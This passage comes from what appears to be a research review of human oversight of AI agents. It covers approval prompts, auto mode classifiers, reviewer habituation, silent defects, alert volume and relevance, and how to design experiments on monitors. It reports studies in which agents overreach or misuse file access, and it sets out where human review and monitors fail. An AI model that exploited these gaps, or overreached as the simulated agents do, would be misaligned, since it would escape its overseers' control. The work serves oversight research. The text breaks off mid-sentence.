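The direction of the difference is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm. It would be more useful to compare the number of harmful sessions per thousand sessions in each mode, flagged or not.

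### Users who switch prompts off

Many users have turned off most of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, according to Anthropic. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The company says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't entirely clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

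The 97% approval rate covers only prompts that somebody saw, so it excludes users who have switched prompts off, even though these users block no actions. People therefore consider a smaller share of agent actions than one would infer from the approval rate alone.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused their access to files or had a flaw that would allow it. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting that developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sound decision. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can do almost anything. The prompt doesn't show the script's contents, so a developer would learn little from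 reading it carefully.

People post reports like these when something has gone wrong. Users who run an agent unchecked without incident have no reason to post one, so we can't use these reports to estimate how often YOLO mode causes harm.

Zhong and colleagues think users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. That is probably true of many users, but switching prompts off can also be a considered choice. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter. Another, who worked on software that other teams depended on, read and approved every line. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks and could check the results afterwards.

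Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They too found that people adjust their scrutiny, depending on how important the task is, what could go wrong, how much they trust the agent and how rushed they are. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired of being asked. A "don't ask again" button does this by turning a single click, even a hurried one, into a permanent rule.

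### Flags from developers' own monitoring

To estimate the burden on a person reviewing an AI company's internal monitoring, we would need to know how many actions the monitor read, how many it flagged, how many of those a person examined and how many the person judged to be real problems. Anthropic has published some of this information for its auto mode classifier, which wrongly flags roughly 850 of every 10,000 ordinary actions after its first stage and about 40 after its second. A person who had to check every false flag would be interrupted about once every 12 ordinary actions with the first stage alone and about once every 250 with both.

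In ordinary use at the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that the classifier blocked, according to Anthropic. The figure is offered as evidence that the classifier is useful, but with no count of how many blocked actions were dangerous.

These figures cover only what a classifier flagged. They don't include how many flags people examined or what those people decided, so the figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

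The flagged sessions come closest to a measure of alert relevance. Between 94% and 98% of them contained no serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, so few would have been relevant to a reviewer looking only for such harm. This share isn't directly comparable with those in alarm experiments, because the safety pipeline may have flagged many sessions correctly for other reasons, and a model, not a person, graded the harm.

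### Reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how people's reviews of agent-written code changed as they reviewed more of it. They used public records of pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex had submitted to open-source projects over about seven months in 2025. They focused on 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

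They then put the reviews in order of experience, from reviewers' earliest to their latest, and divided them into ten groups. The first and last groups compare as follows:

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

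The approval rates look low because most reviews contained comments but no verdict. Among reviews with a verdict, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%.

Yu and colleagues also compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews and found that approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This rise is smaller than the one between the very first and very last reviews, as expected if approval climbs steadily, because the halves also include the reviews in between. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change.

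Habituation would produce this pattern, because people who have approved many sound pull requests may stop reading them closely. Justified trust would also produce it, because reviewers should approve more code if the code improved or if they learned correctly that it was usually sound.

The researchers tried to rule out some other explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers didn't have less to read in each one. Nor did people become more lenient towards all code. In January, reviewers approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of people's in the same projects. By June, their approval rate was about ten percentage points higher for agents' code than for people's. This shows that the change was specific to agents, but we would expect that under either explanation, because all four of the main agents received updates during the year.

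Approval was also more closely correlated with a reviewer's experience than with the date. This suggests that better agents aren't the only explanation, because an update reaches new and experienced reviewers at the same time. The evidence isn't strong, since each person's experience grows over time and the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also receive better pull requests because they have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

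Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, mainly because of the fall in comments. They argue that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to have larger falls in comments (a correlation of −0.56).

This argument is less convincing than it looks, because reviewers usually comment when they find a problem or have a question, and they can read carefully without doing either. If the code has fewer problems, a careful reviewer will approve more and comment less, which produces the same negative correlation. Reviewers can also reasonably check somewhat less once a source has proved reliable.

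The typical delay between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This probably reflects longer queues, not slower reading, which suggests that reviewers were getting busier. Some of the fall in comments could therefore be due to overload rather than habituation.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether the rising approval rate reflected habituation or justified trust. Comparing how many defects reviewers approved in their earliest and latest reviews would show whether they had become worse or better at their job.

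### Defects that pass the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) knew how good the agent's code was because they planted the defects. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In another two, its code had an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, its code broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks.

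A failed check works like an alert, and a passed check works like the absence of one. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). When participants missed a defect and rated their confidence in the code, they chose four or five out of five 79% of the time.

In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed a defect, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, such as running the code themselves. But in 23 cases, the extra checking was too general to be likely to help, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Judging reviewers by how often they click, scroll or run tests would therefore overstate how well they oversee an agent.

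The researchers also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next task. When a silent defect came immediately after a failed check, people fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. This suggests that a single success may be enough to undo the effect of a failure. That would be a problem for people who supervise reliable agents, because they may see dozens of successes between failures.

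However, this result is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks varied in difficulty. People fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it only suggestive. Overall, people fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

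A broader form of feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and some learned that code they thought was fine had failed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, though their confidence barely changed. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better aimed at the requirements. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every participant received the feedback.

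Two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions in this experiment had a defect, so people who missed defects had not learned that problems were rare. They also had only six pieces of work to examine. The silent defects were hard to find because someone had to think of the right test.

### Unsafe requests that were not rare

Approval prompts can fail in the same way. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, six of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user had said to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, but the request didn't show that the file contained the detailed invoices.

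People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. The fullest version added the user's original instruction, the agent's earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do overall. People who saw that version approved 24% of the unsafe requests and 86% of the safe ones. These rates give a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.3 for the conventional prompt and 1.8 for the fullest version, while the criterion ($c$) falls from about 0.75 to 0.2. People with more information were better at telling safe and unsafe requests apart, and they also needed less evidence to refuse one.

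People with the conventional prompt let through more than half of the unsafe requests. A long queue can't explain this, because they made only 12 decisions, and neither can the rarity of unsafe requests, because half of the requests deserved a refusal. Much of the evidence they needed wasn't on the screen. The volunteers were unpaid and each version had only 20 reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two versions is large. It suggests that reviewers with a shorter and more relevant queue would still let many unsafe actions through if the prompts were as uninformative as these.

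### Fewer prompts, but more approvals

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, changed how many prompts people received. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, bookings and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls *overreach*. These seven included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

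One group had to approve or deny every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and sending the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

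| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about overreach, per person | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Share of prompts about overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

User-written rules cut prompts by about two-fifths but blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when people approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

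Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through 15.

The approval rate of 67% isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because "never" rules blocked some actions before a prompt could appear. The people who set those rules would probably have refused many of those actions if asked. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if we count every blocked action as a refusal, 60% of all overreach still went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve every action.

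Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Or, having chosen "ask" rather than "never", they may have treated each prompt as confirming something they had accepted in principle. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so participants seem not to have noticed any difference in protection.

Automated review tests the effect of a better queue more directly. People in this group saw the same seven prompts about overreach as people who had to review every action, but only three about necessary actions instead of 11, so their queue was much shorter and more relevant. They spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds on average instead of eight, though prompts about overreach may take longer to judge. Yet they approved slightly more of the overreach (46% instead of 40%). That difference could easily be due to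 chance, but a large improvement looks unlikely.

The experiment might have hidden a benefit of fewer prompts. People in the automated group may have assumed that the model had already screened out anything bad, which would offset that benefit. A day with 18 actions was also probably too short for people's attention to decline. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate was lowest after 50 or more prompts.

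Approving an action in this experiment wasn't always a mistake. Yan counted any action beyond the user's request as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. More than 80% of each group approved that call when asked. But the group with rules also had the highest approval rate for reading private messages (74%, compared with 35% among people asked to approve every action), which is harder to justify as helpful initiative.

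Assignment to groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. The extra recruits don't seem to explain the gap, which was slightly larger among the 94 people originally assigned at random.

The harder problem is that the groups differed in several ways at once. Writing rules changed how many prompts people saw, which actions the prompts were about, and what people had thought about and committed to before the first prompt. The experiment shows that this way of reducing prompts gave weaker protection than asking about everything. It can't show whether having fewer prompts helped, made no difference or did harm, because any such effect can't be separated from the effect of writing the rules.

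## Whether volume and relevance can be separated in an experiment

Researchers can change the number of alerts while keeping relevance constant, or change relevance while keeping the number constant. Either way, the number of true alerts changes too. True alerts give reviewers practice and remind them that problems occur, so someone who sees 20 of them may do better than someone who sees four. An experiment can therefore vary volume and relevance separately, but it can't fully isolate the effect of either from the effect of the number of true alerts.

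### Three linked quantities

If a queue holds $V$ alerts, of which $T$ are true, its relevance is $R = T/V$. (This assumes, as most experiments do, that every true alert deserves action.) Any two of these quantities fix the third. Suppose researchers randomly assign reviewers to one of four queues:

| | 10% true | 50% true |
|---|---|---|
| 40 alerts | 4 true, 36 false | 20 true, 20 false |
| 200 alerts | 20 true, 180 false | 100 true, 100 false |

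No two of these queues differ in only one quantity, because queues that match on two of them must also match on the third. Each comparison can still rule something out:

| Comparison | Same | Different | What a difference in catch rate would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or 200 alerts, at the same relevance | Relevance | Volume, true alerts | Relevance isn't the only influence |
| 10% or 50% true, with the same number of alerts | Volume | Relevance, true alerts | Volume isn't the only influence |
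| 40 alerts at 50%, or 200 at 10% | True alerts | Volume, relevance | The number of true alerts isn't the only influence |
| 40 alerts at 10%, or 200 at 50% | Nothing | All three | Very little |

These comparisons are also useful because they match changes that an organisation might make. If a company runs five times as many agents with the same monitor, its reviewers get five times as many alerts at the same relevance. If an engineer removes 160 false alerts without losing any true ones, a queue of 200 alerts at 10% relevance becomes one of 40 at 50%. A company that only wants to know whether such a change helps can test it directly. Separating volume from relevance matters when researchers want to know why the change helped, or to predict what a different change would do.

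To see what they can't learn, suppose all three quantities affect the catch rate $q$ (expressed as log-odds):

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + \beta_V \ln V + \beta_R \ln R + \beta_T \ln T$$

Since $T = VR$, we can replace $\ln T$ with $\ln V + \ln R$:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + (\beta_V + \beta_T)\ln V + (\beta_R + \beta_T)\ln R$$

The experiment can estimate the two sums in brackets, but not the three separate effects. If $\beta_V$ is −0.3 and $\beta_T$ is +0.3, the harm from extra alerts cancels the benefit of extra practice. Researchers who compared 40 alerts with 200 at the same relevance would find no difference, and recruiting more people wouldn't separate the two effects. Demographers have the same problem when they try to separate the effects of a person's age, year of birth and the current year.

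### Pace and accumulation

Researchers who vary the number of alerts can't keep both the session length and the time per alert the same. Suppose one group gets 40 alerts and another gets 200. If both groups work for 40 minutes, the first gets one alert a minute and the second gets one every 12 seconds. If both get a minute per alert, the second group has to work for three hours and 20 minutes. Researchers therefore have to distinguish *pace*, the number of alerts per minute, from *accumulation*, the number a reviewer has received so far. Overload should depend mostly on pace, and habituation mostly on accumulation.

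Accumulation equals average pace multiplied by elapsed time, so here too, fixing any two of them fixes the third. In the 40-minute version, if the same harmful action is the 35th alert in both queues, the slow group reaches it in minute 35 and the fast group in minute 7. If it appears in minute 35 for both groups instead, it is the 35th alert for the slow group and the 175th for the fast one.

Changing the pace partway through a session gets around some of this. One group could receive five alerts a minute for 40 minutes, while another receives one a minute for 20 minutes and then five a minute for 20. In minute 30, both groups are working at the same pace and have worked for the same time, but the first has had 150 alerts and the second 70. A lower catch rate in the first group would point to accumulation. (The test shouldn't come straight after the change, when the second group may still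 be adjusting.)

In ordinary work, reviewers often set their own pace. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* gives the examples of a security officer who stops to inspect a bag more carefully and a radiologist who decides when to move to the next image. People answering approval prompts also choose when to respond. If the reviewers who answer fastest miss the most, carelessness may explain both their speed and their misses. To test whether a fast pace itself causes misses, researchers have to control how much time people get.

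### Early vigilance experiments

Psychologists studying vigilance faced these problems in the 1960s. In their experiments, people watched a stream of items, called *events*, and reported the few that were *signals*. If we treat each event as an alert, the share of events that are signals corresponds to relevance.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that people detected a larger share of signals when there were more of them per hour. But adding signals to a stream also makes them a larger share of what people see. In 1961 W. P. Colquhoun tried to tell these explanations apart by varying the number of "unwanted" signals, which people had to ignore. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes his three conditions, in which people judged the brightness of lights for 40 minutes:

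| Wanted signals | Unwanted signals | Share wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 72 | 50% |
| 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 12 | 132 | 8% |

These correspond to three of the four queues above. The missing one would have had 24 items, two of them wanted. People did worst with 12 wanted and 132 unwanted signals. They did better with 12 of each, and the number of wanted signals can't explain the difference because it was the same in both conditions. Colquhoun concluded that the share of wanted signals mattered, not just their number per hour.

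But people did best with 72 of each, even though the share was 50% there and with 12 of each. If that difference is real, the share isn't the whole explanation either. Detection also declined during the session in both 50% conditions but not in the 8% condition, which had the worst detection overall. A change to a queue could therefore raise the average detection rate even if reviewers still get worse as they work.

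The effects of how fast events come and what share of them are signals are easy to confuse, as a 1964 experiment by Jerison and Pickett shows. People watched for 15 signals in 80 minutes and detected about 90% of them when events came slowly, but only 30% when events came much faster. (Reece gives the faster pace as 15 events a minute, but the signal probability she reports fits 30.) Reece points out that the extra events also made signals a smaller share of the total, so either change could have caused the drop.

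Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, tested five groups for 40 minutes each, with signal probabilities from 0.02 to 0.36. When signals were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also gave more false reports. The researchers concluded that signal probability changed how readily people reported a signal (their criterion), not how well they could recognise one (their sensitivity). At the same pace of presentation, a rise from 0.02 to 0.36 also means 18 times as many signals, so this experiment doesn't separate the share of signals from their number. It does show why researchers need to count false reports, since from detections alone they might have concluded that people had become better at recognising signals.

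Sensitivity doesn't always stay the same, however. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, a conference abstract, 56 people watched for images that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Target probability affected both their sensitivity and how often they responded.

Loeb and Binford (1968) made the most thorough of the early attempts, in *Variation in performance on auditory and visual monitoring tasks*. They assigned 112 people to seven groups. Six groups got 6, 12 or 24 events a minute, with either one signal a minute or one every two minutes. The seventh got 12 events a minute, two of them signals. Everyone spent an hour listening for louder bursts of noise and another hour watching for a light that jumped twice its usual distance.

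This design let them compare groups with the same share of signals at different paces. For example, when one event in 12 was a signal, signals came every two minutes at the slowest pace and every minute at the middle pace. If only the share mattered, these groups should have done equally well. In the visual task, people detected about the same proportion of signals at both paces. In the listening task, they detected more at the slower pace when signals made up a sixth or a twenty-fourth of events, but not when they made up a twelfth. Overall, pace affected detection more than the number of signals did. But every session lasted an hour, so the fastest groups also judged 1,440 events instead of 360, and we can't tell whether the faster pace or the larger number of events made them worse.

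### Removing irrelevant security alerts

A more recent experiment kept the number of attacks constant and removed unnecessary alerts. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that injects synthetic attacks into network traffic, so that a security team can measure how well its analysts find them. The researchers tried it on 124 master's students, who worked mostly in pairs.

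About half of the pairs used the detection software's default set of 19,731 rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules that report activity the university's security team wasn't looking for, such as the use of chat programs or the anonymity network Tor. This was 14% of the rules, but not necessarily 14% of the alerts, because some rules produce far more alerts than others. The two injected attacks didn't trigger any of the rules that were switched off, so everyone got the same alerts about the attacks.

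In a 50-minute session, 57% of pairs with the default rules reported at least one of the two attacks, compared with 71% of pairs with the reduced set. The whole improvement may have come from the attack that produced a single high-priority alert. The odds that a pair reported that attack were about three times as high with the reduced set. For the other attack, which produced several such alerts, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This makes sense if irrelevant alerts mainly hide problems that appear only once in the queue.

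The odds of finding both attacks were more than eight times as high with the reduced set, but that figure is based on very few pairs. The published totals imply that about seven pairs found both with the reduced set and about one did with the default rules.

The experiment is like comparing a queue of 200 alerts, 10% of them relevant, with a queue of 40 alerts, 50% of them relevant. Both queues contain 20 relevant alerts, but the second has fewer irrelevant ones. The experiment is reasonable evidence that removing irrelevant alerts helps, but it can't show whether the shorter queue or the higher relevance was responsible.

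The students with fewer alerts also submitted more reports in total (89 versus 73), and most reports in both groups were about something other than the injected attacks. The group with fewer alerts may have had time to follow more leads or been more willing to report anything suspicious. Both groups had an unusually strong reason to report, because false reports carried no penalty and everyone knew that at least one attack was coming.

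### What other designs changed

The main experiments on alarms and AI agents also changed several things together:

| Study | What differed between people | What stayed the same | What changed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues | Share of containers that were faulty | Pace of containers, accuracy of the alarm | Relevance, alarms per 100 containers (about 42 to 73), true alarms (about 4 to 65) |
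| Roden and Layman | Share of alerts that were true | 50 alerts each | True alerts (25 or 7) |
| Yan, automated review | Which actions needed approval | Seven prompts about overreach | Volume, relevance, possible trust in the automated review |
| Ancker and colleagues | Reminders per visit, without random assignment | Type of software | Patients, workload, probably relevance |
| Anthropic | When the dangerous prompt appeared | One dangerous prompt each | Earlier prompts, elapsed time, experience of harmless prompts |

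None of these designs includes all four queues. Roden and Layman held volume constant, so their experiment gives the clearest comparison of relevance, although the number of true alerts still differed. None of the experiments varied volume while holding relevance constant, which would best show whether reviewers do worse simply because they get more alerts.

The decline among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts could reflect habituation or a growing belief that dangerous prompts are rare. A simple model shows how quickly that belief could form. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how common they are and considers every rate equally likely. After $n$ harmless prompts in a row, the estimated chance that the next one is dangerous is

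$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

A tester who has seen only safe commands could reasonably estimate the chance that the next one is dangerous at about 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50. The tester could therefore become less suspicious by reasoning correctly from experience, without fatigue or habituation. To separate these explanations, researchers could give some testers several dangerous commands early in the session. If those testers still did badly after 50 prompts, a belief that danger was rare would be a less likely explanation.

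### A design for AI oversight

A better experiment would use all four queues and put the same *probes* (planted alerts for which the researchers know the right answer) in each. Without probes, a queue with more true alerts may also happen to contain easier alerts. In Roden and Layman's data, the share of people who classified an alert correctly ranged from 16% to 100% across alerts. Their test software is free to adapt, but their 30 true and 43 false alerts are too few to fill the largest queues without repetition.

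The probes have to be part of the planned number of true alerts, not additions to it. In a 1964 experiment by Wilkinson that Reece describes, people detected more signals when the researcher added 40 artificial ones that were identical to the real ones, but they also gave more false alarms. From their point of view, signals had simply become more common. Adding four harmful probes to the queue of 40 alerts with 10% true would raise its relevance to 18%, while adding them to the queue of 200 alerts with 50% true would barely change it. Using four probes as part of each queue avoids this:

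| | 40 alerts, 10% true | 40 alerts, 50% true | 200 alerts, 10% true | 200 alerts, 50% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful probes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Other true alerts | 0 | 16 | 16 | 96 |
| False alerts | 36 | 20 | 180 | 100 |

The timing of the probes also matters. In a 40-minute session, the probes could be alerts 5, 15, 25 and 35 in the short queues, where one alert would arrive each minute. Half of the people with 200 alerts would see the probes at the same positions, all within the first seven minutes. The other half would see them in minutes 5, 15, 25 and 35, as alerts 25, 75, 125 and 175. Comparing these halves would show whether performance falls over the session when the pace is constant. Adding a group whose pace changes partway through would help separate the effect of the number of alerts already seen from the effect of elapsed time.

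Researchers also have to decide how participants learn what share of alerts is true. If participants learn it from the queue, what they see depends heavily on chance. With four true alerts at random positions among 40, about 30% of participants would see none in the first ten. Participants who miss most true alerts and get no feedback would also underestimate relevance. Telling everyone the share at the start avoids both problems, but real reviewers rarely know it.

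A practice session can create false expectations too. In two experiments from the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley trained people with a signal probability of either 0.18 or 0.02, then tested them at one of those two levels. According to Reece, people who had trained with more signals detected more in the later session. Performance declined most among people whose test didn't match their training. If everyone in an oversight experiment practised on a batch where half the commands were dangerous, the people who then received the 10% queues would start out expecting too many dangerous commands.

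It would be simplest to tell people the share, let them practise with it, and give feedback only during practice, as Manzey and colleagues did. Repeating the experiment without telling people the share would then show how much the results depend on their knowing it. Feedback during the session should be tested in a separate comparison, because it can make people stricter or looser about what they count as a problem.

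Participants should also have other paid work to do and be able to investigate an alert, with each investigation taking a fixed amount of time. In the chemical plant experiments, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check alarms and weren't too busy. An experiment without checking or other work might find an effect of relevance that wouldn't occur in practice, or miss one that would.

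### Scoring the reviewers

The catch rate on the probes is the main result, but someone who refuses every request would catch every probe. To calculate sensitivity and criterion as well, researchers need to include in each queue a fixed set of harmless requests that look suspicious, such as deleting a temporary folder whose name resembles that of an important one.

The harmless requests must be difficult enough that people refuse some of them. *Beyond detection rate* explains that if false alarms are already close to zero at the start of a session, a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity, because both reduce detections and false alarms are too low to fall noticeably. Loeb and Binford had to estimate values where people had no false alarms or no misses, and they suspected that this explained some of the very high criterion values in vigilance research.

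An experiment can also measure how long people spend on each alert and how much of their other work they finish. A group that catches slightly more problems but completes half as much other work hasn't necessarily done better.

Finally, the score should reflect how much harm reviewers stop. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Their experiment simulated the analysts' decisions, so it doesn't show how people behave, but the scoring method also works for human reviewers. With their weights, a reviewer who approved everything in the queue of 40 alerts, 10% of them true, would get 40 penalty points, ten for each of the four missed problems. A reviewer who refused everything would get 36, one for each harmless request. Two reviewers who read nothing could therefore get similar scores,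 so researchers should report sensitivity alongside the penalty.

### How many people it would take

Suppose each person sees one probe, and researchers want to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's experiment. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference with a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \left[\frac{1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}{p_1-p_2}\right]^2$$

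where $p_1 = 0.17$, $p_2 = 0.05$ and $\bar p = 0.11$ is their average. The top of the fraction comes to about 1.233, so $n = (1.233/0.12)^2 \approx 106$ people per group, or 212 in total. A common correction for small counts raises this to about 122 per group. If the catch rate fell only to 10%, each group would need about 373 people.

Showing that volume matters more when relevance is low takes a larger sample, because the result combines the random error from four groups. Suppose the longer queue reduces the catch rate from 17% to 5% when 10% of alerts are true, but leaves it at 17% when half are true. Detecting that difference would take about 257 people per group, or 1,028 in total, which is close to the number of testers Anthropic hired. If the longer queue also reduced the catch rate from 17% to 11% when half of alerts are true, the experiment would need about 930 people per group.

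Using four probes per person reduces the number of people needed, but not to a quarter, because some people catch far more probes than others. If the correlation between one person's results on different probes is 0.3 (a guess), four probes provide as much information as testing about 2.1 people with one probe each. Each group would then need about 122 people instead of 257. However, someone who catches the first probe may be more careful afterwards, so researchers should also analyse the first probe on its own, although that analysis is less likely to detect a difference.

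### Paid testers and real work

Even a well-designed experiment with paid testers may give the wrong catch rate for people who review their own agents, because testers have less at stake and know less about the project. False alerts should also do less damage in ordinary work, where a developer who knows the project can dismiss them quickly.

The vigilance experiments that Reece reviews gave mixed results on whether paying testers for good decisions can make up for the low stakes. In 1966, Levine found that high penalties for both misses and false alarms made people demand much more evidence by the end of a session. In 1971, Williges found that payments and penalties had no significant effect when people also knew how common signals were. In 1972, Guralnick found almost no effect from offering $25 to the person with the most points. Reece suggests that most people had too little chance of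 winning to care. A bonus that depends on each person's own decisions would be a better test, but it still wouldn't reproduce the stakes of losing a database.

Real problems can also be too rare to reproduce in a single session. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 100 a day, a dangerous one appears about once every ten working days. Even the less relevant queues in the four-group design contain a far larger share of problems, so the experiment may overstate reviewers' performance, as the laboratory session in the mammogram study may have overstated radiologists'.

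A single session can't show how performance changes with experience. In Reece's first experiment, people's detection declined during each of the first three daily sessions but stayed steady during the fourth and fifth. Reviewers with months of practice may not show the same decline as someone hired for an afternoon. They may also have become habituated before the experiment began.

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its exact size. For example, the tendency to demand more evidence when problems are rare was as strong in professionals as in novices. But even if a shorter queue doesn't help testers, it might still help reviewers who have had long queues for months.

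Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by running the experiment during real work. Rosso and colleagues designed their tool to let a security team inject attacks into its live system without telling analysts when the attacks will come or what they will look like. A company could do the same with approval prompts. If it changed only the text a developer sees, as Anthropic did, a mistaken approval would do no damage. The company could then randomly vary the length of each reviewer's queue from week to week and compare each reviewer's results across those weeks.

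Even then, a company can't safely withhold real alerts to shorten a queue unless someone else reviews them. Probes must also be rare. If a developer normally sees one dangerous prompt every two weeks, adding even one probe a week would triple the number. At that rate, each developer would provide only about 12 results in three months, so the company would need many developers or a long experiment.

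## How many alerts to send to a reviewer

No single number of alerts is right for every reviewer. A monitor with a lower alert threshold sends the reviewer more of the harmful actions, but the extra alerts take time and may make the reviewer worse at judging all of them. The best threshold for the monitor and reviewer together can therefore be much higher than the one that looks best for the monitor alone. Several models calculate this threshold, but most rely on assumptions about reviewers' behavior rather than measurements of it.

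### Monitor and reviewer as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and the cockpit or power plant operator who acts on it as a single detection system. The system's performance depended heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own, but this threshold did not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could improve performance a great deal by choosing the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

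A more lenient alert threshold can sometimes work better than a stricter one. In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, pilots with the more lenient alert were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (a $d'$ of 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the stricter alert), although the alert's sensitivity was only slightly higher. The researchers couldn't fully explain the size of the gain, and only 12 pilots used each threshold. About 70% of the alerts were true even at the lenient setting, and the researchers warn against expecting the same benefit where real problems are rare and most alerts are false.

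The value of a second look also depends on whether the reviewer sees anything that the monitor doesn't. In Sorkin and Woods's model, the alarm and the operator each receive noisy evidence, and some of the noise is common to both. Suppose a monitor and a reviewer are equally sensitive, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. Someone who combined their evidence perfectly would have a sensitivity of

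$$d'_{\text{pair}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Together, the monitor and reviewer do 41% better than either alone if their errors are independent, 15% better if the correlation is 0.5, and no better if they always make the same errors. A developer who knows what the agent was supposed to do has some independent evidence, but a reviewer who sees only the command the monitor has already read has much less.

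### When a longer queue stops more harm

In the example of 10,000 agent actions, the strict threshold gives a reviewer 34 alerts, 14 of them true, and the lenient one gives 218 alerts, 18 of them true. If the reviewer's catch rates are $q_S$ and $q_L$, the lenient setting stops more harmful actions when

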